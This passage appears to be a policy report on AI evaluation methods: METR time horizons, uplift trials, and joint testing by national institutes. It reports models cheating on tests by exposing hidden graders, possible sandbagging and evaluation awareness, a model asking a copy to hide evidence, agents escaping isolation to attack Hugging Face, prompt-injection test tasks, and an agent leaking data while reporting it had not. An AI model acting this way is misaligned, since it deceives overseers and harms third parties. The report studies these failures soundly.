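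The precautionary view is more convincing for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can quickly loosen a filter that proves too strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's. Starting early also gives a company time to find where its protections fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported from Anthropic's own risk report that the company had left its biology classifiers off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over 11 months. The choice is harder for open-weight models, because real caution means keeping the weights private, and a false alarm then deprives everyone of the model.

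Developers also need a way to decide when to lift precautionary safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but a null result from a small trial would not be enough evidence for that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also help, because more people would finish. Developers could state in advance how much uplift they would accept, and loosen the safeguards only if a trial ruled out anything larger.

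GovAI's article recommends running a trial about every six months to check the written tests, and says the main barrier is a shortage of skilled staff, not of money. It also calls for new trials with experts, who may be able to use model advice that a novice would misunderstand. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be able to host such trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so two of the companies whose models it would need to test could provide most of its resources.

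## METR's time horizon and the limits of a single number

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley with about 30 staff, compares models directly with people, whereas the laboratory trial compared people with and without a model's help. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of these figures as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Kapoor and colleagues note that safety organisations and policy analysts also cite it as evidence of rapid progress.

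### How METR calculates the time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score all of them. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

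METR next runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^k has to equal 1/4, so *t* is h × 4^(−1/k). If *h* is two hours and *k* is 0.8 (an illustrative value), the 80% horizon is only 21 minutes. The 99% horizon on the same curve would be 23 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

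A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

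### Why the number appeals to policymakers

A minister who has never heard of a benchmark can understand hours of work. Unlike percentages, hours have no maximum, and they also allow comparisons over many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

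A trend like this lets governments plan ahead. Suppose officials in February 2026 wanted to know when models would be able to complete tasks that take people a 40-hour working week. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 40 would take about 1.7 doublings (log₂(40/12)), which is seven months if the horizon doubles every four months and a year if it doubles every seven. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months later, and METR found in its November 2026 update that the model could finish tasks of about a work week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The seven-month forecast was almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because the 12-hour starting estimate was very uncertain.

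People who know the measure well have tended to predict time horizons that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, when she was working at METR, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

The forecast assumes that horizons on METR's tasks are relevant to the work governments care about. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but were at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic problem that going from one hour to two need not be the same improvement in ability as going from 16 to 32. "Exponential progress" then describes the length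 of tasks a model can do, and is weaker evidence of how fast its underlying ability is growing.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes or involve other agents, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His objections cast more doubt on the length of the time horizons than on their growth trend. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as typical professionals, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias changed as tasks got longer. That is possible, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

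### What happens when a model passes most of the tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

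In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. Six runs on each give 30 results, but a model that succeeds once on a task often succeeds every time, so the upper part of the curve depends on little more than five independent observations. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

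The choice of tasks also changes the scores of older models. When METR (2026) moved from an earlier set of 170 tasks to the set of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Most of these changes lie within the published margins of error, and more tasks should give a better measure. But a law that set a threshold in hours would also have to specify the set of tasks. Otherwise, a private organisation could move a model above or below the threshold by updating the tasks.

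METR's November update added much longer tasks to address the shortage of hard ones, and Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the update's title that the abilities models need for AI research are "getting harder to measure", which suggests that the extra tasks did not solve the problem.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a hypothetical 40-hour rule

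Cheating created a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

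METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with them excluded and with them counted as successes. No law requires extra safeguards for models with a 50% horizon of 40 hours or more, but if one did, the choice of scoring method could determine whether a model needed them.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Under a 40-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
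| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No extra safeguards |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Extra safeguards |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range | Extra safeguards |

Scoring cheating as failure is sensible because an employer who wants working software gets nothing from a program that only passes the tests. But the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, and a score of zero hides that. Leaving the runs out avoids having to call them failures or successes, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill the task wasn't meant to measure, although the ability to break into a test environment is itself worrying in a model that might be dangerous.

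A legislator could try to avoid the problem by basing the rule on the confidence interval. A rule that required safeguards whenever the interval's upper limit reached 40 hours would cover Sol even if cheating counted as failure. If the rule used the lower limit instead, Sol would be exempt even with the cheating runs left out. The result would then depend less on the scoring, but it would also depend on how cautious the legislator wanted to be, which no test can settle.

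METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied very little on the time horizon.

Anthropic has a real threshold with a similar difficulty. It has promised specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's review inside the company put the pace at about double that of a year earlier. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold.

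### Fourteen months from unsolved to saturated

Harder tests soon become easy for newer models. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described as complete saturation.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI had found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the 50 original Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The correction explains little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the valid ones.

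UK AISI had a similar experience with Zero Energy, the simulated network it spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget.

Governments agree on standards much more slowly. The Bletchley participants promised in November 2023 to develop shared standards "in due course", and three years later the UK was still promising to publish details of new standards for discussion. In that time, two successive sets of problems like FrontierMath's hardest could have gone from nearly unsolved to saturated. A standard that prescribed particular tasks could therefore be obsolete by the time it was published. Rules for running and reporting tests should last longer. For example, a rule about how to count cheating would have been useful for Sol and would be just as useful for later models, whatever tasks they were tested on.

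### Work that a program cannot score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, which are harder to train models for than tasks with automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

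Results from workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research is probably between two and three hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index.

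Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate models' ability to do real research, and that the gap is widening. Part of the gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code, so a three-hour job for an insider might take METR's contractor a day. But this can hardly explain a difference between a few hours and a week. Naam's criticism is a good reason not to use the time horizon to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it does not show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

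The criticism also applies less to hacking. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so a model can try again until it succeeds, much as it can in METR's tasks. The score can therefore be a fairly good warning to people who defend networks even if it is a poor guide to the labour market.

METR has also experimented with a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tried it with six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people achieved more for the same money. The measure includes the cost of running experiments, which the time horizon leaves out, but so far it covers only one kind of work.

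### Models that recognise a test

A capability score shows what a model can do only if the model is trying. A model may recognise a test, perhaps from a fictional company name or files that look too tidy. It might then behave better than usual in a propensity test, or deliberately do badly in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could have a reason to sandbag if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it.

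In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers often look for such awareness in the model's written reasoning, and this method misses any that does not appear there.

OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. Its scores on some biology tests were also slightly lower. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and worries that the model might have been sandbagging in biology, though he says this comes more from a general concern than from the scores. Evaluation awareness makes sandbagging possible but is not evidence that it happened, and a small drop in scores has more ordinary explanations, such as chance or training that favoured other skills.

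METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because it thought the monitoring would probably also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. In one incident at OpenAI, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An outsider who tests a finished model cannot tell whether it behaves better or has become better at hiding misbehaviour. METR says that telling the difference would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

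This argument makes good behaviour hard to interpret, but it is not proof of danger, since a model that really had improved would also misbehave less. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence other than the test score, such as records of how the model behaved during training or in ordinary use.

### The test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI cyber evaluation harmed Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with it. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which later investigated, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

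METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. This resembles what Sol did when it extracted hidden code, except that the agents had left the test environment and broken into someone else's systems. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

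The conditions that bring out a model's full hacking ability, such as good tools and long runs without refusals, also increase the damage if the agents escape. Tighter isolation lowers this risk, but a sealed network without real websites or users is easier to recognise as a test. Evaluators testing hacking should put safety ahead of realism, because harming people who never agreed to take part is worse than losing some information from a less realistic test.

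### Open-world evaluations, transcripts and safety cases

Kapoor's group wants to supplement benchmarks with what it calls open-world evaluations. These give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and people closely study what it does. Someone may step in to help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In one case, Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for about $20,000. Repeating that for hundreds of tasks would be too expensive.

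These evaluations can give early warning of abilities that may soon become common. In the group's App Store test, the job cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. An average score would not have shown how little the building cost. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The group told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing, so the company could prepare for a surge in automated submissions.

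The remaining assumption is that one success under favourable conditions is evidence of how a model would do on other attempts and other tasks. People who help the model can also contribute more than they realise. Because many of these evaluations use live services, they are poorly suited to testing hacking or biology capabilities, where early warning would matter most.

Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, also helps with ordinary benchmarks, because it can show whether a model solved a task, cheated, refused or ran into a broken tool. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them. This is partly why a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. National institutes have begun to agree on guidance for such reviews.

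Transcript review works only if the important evidence is in the transcript and someone finds it. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor's group acknowledges that even automated review may miss things. Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and even if they had agreed completely, METR would not have known which of Sol's three scores to use.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it will not cause a serious cyberattack while a company uses it internally. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary skill, or that monitoring and isolation would stop it even if it had that skill. Because a safety case does not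 depend on a single test, the argument from isolation can still hold if the time horizon turns out to be unreliable.

A safety case must also state each assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it. For OpenAI's July evaluation, it would have had to claim that the agents could not communicate with one another or reach outside systems, and an outside team could have tried to disprove both claims before the test began. But a safety case covers only the risks its author thinks of, so it would have helped in July only if someone had thought to ask whether 1,200 separate agents might organise themselves.

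## Three joint testing exercises by national institutes

METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one evaluation, depending on how it scored cheating. When several governments test the same model, each makes many such choices, so their results may differ even if the model behaves the same way each time. National institutes held three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 to find out which choices matter. The exercises studied testing methods and did not certify any frontier model as safe. They were separate from the pre-deployment tests that the US and UK institutes ran on models such as o1.

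The institutes belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member of the group. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The new name dropped "safety" and emphasized measurement, the main subject of the joint exercises from the start.

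### Three institutes test one model

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably saturated, but this mattered little because they wanted to compare testers rather than models.

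The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the three teams' GSM8K scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and differences in the software that picked out the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than 60% of the errors Singapore had first recorded therefore came from its test setup rather than the model.

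The teams deliberately gave the model different instructions on SQuAD2.0. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent extra time improving its prompts, and got 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 with simple instructions and four examples, and the UK got 73.3 with simple instructions alone.

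None of these three scores is a mistake. The American figure is the best evidence of what the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. As with the hypothetical 40-hour rule, though, the testing method could decide whether a rule applies to a model. A rule for models scoring above 80 would have covered Llama 3.1 under the US test but not under the UK one.

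Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which took place in February 2025 and involved native speakers. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 699 prompts, some of them harmless, covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. People fluent in each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable,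 meaning safe and relevant, and a third AI model judged the same answers.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Acceptability rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but none was more than about 10–15% lower. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the acceptability rate in English was below that of the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other.

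The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It most often erred on answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The human annotator rejected the answer for including this detail, but the judge accepted it because of the warnings.

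The native speakers also found faults in the test itself. One prompt was written as if T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were still under copyright. The Canadian institute, which evaluated the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The right answer depended on the country as well as the language, so even a perfect translation would not have corrected this fault.

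The UK led a separate strand on hacking. France contributed a benchmark of its own, while Japan and Korea translated benchmarks into their languages.

### Fraud and data leaks by AI agents

The first two exercises tested models' answers to questions. The third, in July 2025, tested agents that could use tools such as email or a file system, and every member except the US took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

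*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks for the fraud and leakage strand. Singapore gave these tasks to two models in each of nine languages. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could send real money or data. The tasks put the agent in three kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses |
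| The user's request is harmless, but the material contains a hidden instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The hidden instruction does not succeed |
| The user's request is harmless but vague or risky | Post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | The agent does the task safely or asks for clarification |

The larger model, Model A, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Each result comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

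The low pass rates are also weaker evidence of danger than they appear, because an agent failed the third kind of task if it could not operate its tools, even if it did nothing unsafe. These technical failures occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, because they saw many more failed tool calls in that language. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improved. A government that relied on the pass rate alone could mistake this lack of skill for a working safeguard.

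### When automated judges disagree with people

Evaluators would like an AI model to score agents' actions because people take a long time to read the full record. The institutes tested two models as judges and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. Depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the annotators in 15–36% of cases and Model D in 23–41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%, respectively.

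Errors of this size could change the overall result. If a judge were wrong about 23% of tasks and always in the agent's favour, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 69%. The actual errors went in both directions, but in most languages the judges were more lenient than people. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already partly complied, but some judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished the task.

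Human annotators are not a perfect standard either. They disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were much more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Some of the disagreement between annotators and AI judges therefore comes from unclear rules. Clearer rules would help both, but unclear rules do not explain why one AI judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task and still recorded an "outright refusal".

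A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One model invented an identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as an exercise. In English, the annotators found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. Evaluation awareness may therefore lower an agent's safety score as well as raise it.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

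In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench, the set of challenges used in the o1 test, and on 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. In the standard setup, each model attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time: the prompt, the tools, the token limit or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

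UK AISI analysed the results with HiBayES, its own statistical framework. The analysis jointly estimates the effects of the AI model, benchmark, individual task and each setting, so that a few very hard tasks do not distort the estimate for a setting such as temperature. It also allows temperature to affect each AI model differently.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures clearly reduced Model E's success rate but made little difference to Model F. (In their closing list of findings, Seah and colleagues name Model F as the sensitive one, which contradicts their own results.)

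The same temperature setting can affect models differently. Model F had two other settings that excluded unlikely words, so raising its temperature added less variety. Model E had no such restriction. When its temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, it tried more than twice as many different actions on InterCode, but its average score fell by 39%.

The finding of "no significant effect" for tools is weaker evidence than it seems. The institutes removed the tool for running Python code but left Python itself installed, and the agents found that they could run it from the command line. As a result, Model E used an extra 604 million tokens on InterCode and Model F an extra 372 million. A proper test of whether the models needed Python would have removed it from the machine altogether.

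The institutes ran the models with only two token limits, 2.5 million and 5 million, and used the completed runs to estimate the effect of smaller limits. They counted a run as a success at a smaller limit only if it had succeeded within that number of tokens. This assumes that an agent would have worked in the same way with a smaller limit.

On this estimate, neither model gained much beyond one million tokens, but a very low limit would have led testers to badly underestimate both. Model F solved more than half of the InterCode tasks within 125,000 tokens, while success on Cybench had barely reached 5% by 150,000.

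Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the token limit hardly helped, so reaching the limit did not prove that it was too low. Model E tended to get stuck, and in 55% of its runs it repeated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F was more likely to give up early. The institutes had no Cybench results for Model F with the higher limit, so the evidence on raising the limit for Cybench comes only from Model E.

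Newer models use large token budgets much better. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near 100 million tokens, while these two stopped improving at around one million. That figure is already out of date, but the exercise's advice to check where extra tokens stop helping each model still applies.

Reading the transcripts also revealed faults in the tasks. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, which both models failed every time, the agent tried to download a file but the test machine could not reach the site. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search could not show that these problems caused the failures, and a better model might have found a way around them.

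### Singapore and Korea repeat the same scenarios

The third exercise suggested that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to steal it. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed this up in their own study, published in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine office and personal tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an agent has to send a meeting summary to an outside company without revealing that its own employer is considering suing that company.

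Both institutes tested the same three models on all 12 tasks, ten times each, but built their test environments independently. They scored correctness (whether the agent completed the task) separately from safety (whether it protected the data). This avoided the problem in the third exercise, where a technical failure could count as unsafe behaviour. They also recorded how often a safety criterion did not apply because the agent never got far enough to leak anything.

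The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

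The main findings were the same in both environments. No model was reliably correct and safe, and Model B was the safest. Five of the six pairs of figures differ by less than five percentage points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in one environment and 21 of 60 in the other. In a single comparison, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. In six comparisons, at least one such gap would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so chance remains a possible explanation.

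The institutes agreed less on which model did the tasks best. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's environment, and Model A met the most in Korea's. A company looking for the most competent agent would therefore have chosen a different model depending on which institute's results it used, though this would not have affected its choice if it cared mainly about safety.

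Some of the differences come from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. Singapore excluded eight of Model C's 60 runs on Korea's scenarios because they had exceeded a limit, and found 65% of the rest fully correct. Korea excluded none and found 50% fully correct. Counting the eight runs as failures would have lowered Singapore's figure to 57% and reduced the gap between the institutes from 15 points to 7.

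The agreement on safety is encouraging, but the two tests were only partly independent. Both institutes used the same AI model as judge and the same scoring criteria, so a blind spot in the judge would have affected both sets of results. People checked a 10% sample of the runs. In one refund case, an agent correctly reasoned that it should not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, but then told the customer the rating and recorded that it had kept the rating secret. A judge that relied on the agent's own account would have missed the leak.

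### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues recorded whether each institute in each of the three exercises had helped design the test and whether it had run any models, which gave them 29 records. Singapore and the UK led all three exercises and ran models in each, and the US and Japan each did both in one exercise. Australia ran models in two exercises, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office each did so in one. The published reports contain no mention of Canada or Kenya running a model.

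Kenya, the only African member, first took part in the second exercise, annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework. Kenya was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design without leading a strand, and the only one of the four with no record of running models. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give an institute the power to decide what to test, or to repeat the test later.

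They acknowledge that an institute may have run models without the reports mentioning it, and that the documents cannot show whether Kenya wanted to run the tests. Canada, a rich country, had a role similar to Kenya's, so national income alone does not explain the division of work.

Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they link this to who controlled the tools. That link is doubtful, because the judge in the second exercise did worst in Japanese even though Japan co-led that exercise and ran its own tests.

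It makes good technical sense for one institute to run everything. If nine institutes had each tested their own language with their own software, a difference between the French and Korean results could have come from the software, as the first exercise showed with GSM8K. Working under a lead institute also helped some members become more independent. In the second exercise, Korea only translated, annotated and analysed. In the third, it tested how temperature and model size affected safety, and a year later it built the complete environment for its study with Singapore. The EU's AI Office went from giving advice to running hacking tests.

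Kenya gained experience too, and its staff co-wrote both reports. It had some influence on tests in other languages, since translators adapted its tasks for Hindi by replacing the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. But Kenya does not yet seem to have the resources to go as far as Korea. It has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of dedicated computing power. The software for such tests is free and many models are open-weight, so money for computing may now be a greater obstacle than permission.

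Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and computing power, lead at least one part of the exercise, and keep the right to reuse the data and tools. A small institute may not be able to lead a part of every exercise. Repeating a test is more manageable, and in the second exercise Japan and Australia repeated tests in Japanese and Mandarin after Singapore had run the main ones. If the Network paid for Kenya to do the same in Kiswahili, Kenya would learn to run evaluations, Singapore's results would remain comparable across languages, and everyone would get an independent check. The next joint exercise would be a good time to do this, but Adan and colleagues found that the Network had not published one since July 2025.

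## The Network's guidance, NIST's practices and the making of standards

The joint exercises showed how much small choices, such as the limit on answer length, can change a score. In 2026 the Network wrote guidance on how evaluators should make these choices. The guidance is not binding, and it would have to go through several steps to become a rule that developers must follow.

### Guidance, standards, certification and law

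Guidance is non-binding advice. A technical standard is a document that a recognised body adopts through a formal procedure, usually with consultation and a vote. It must be precise enough for someone to check whether a product or process conforms. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. Certification is an outside body's written confirmation that a company, product or person meets a standard. Laws create duties, and legislators often leave the technical detail to standards.

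American policy often blurs these categories. Abdu and Jacobs observe in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that policymakers cite evaluations as if they had gone through the deliberation and consensus behind a standard. Small groups of researchers wrote most benchmarks without any such process, often to track progress, and a high score deserves only as much authority as their choice of tasks.

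Certification requires more than a published standard. Eswatini's standards authority opened an AI centre in October and is considering certification services, but these depend on validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. There is no validated method for certifying that a frontier model lacks a dangerous capability, because no existing test can establish that.

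### From eight principles to a first document

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the Network's members and industry representatives in San Diego. The results appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions.

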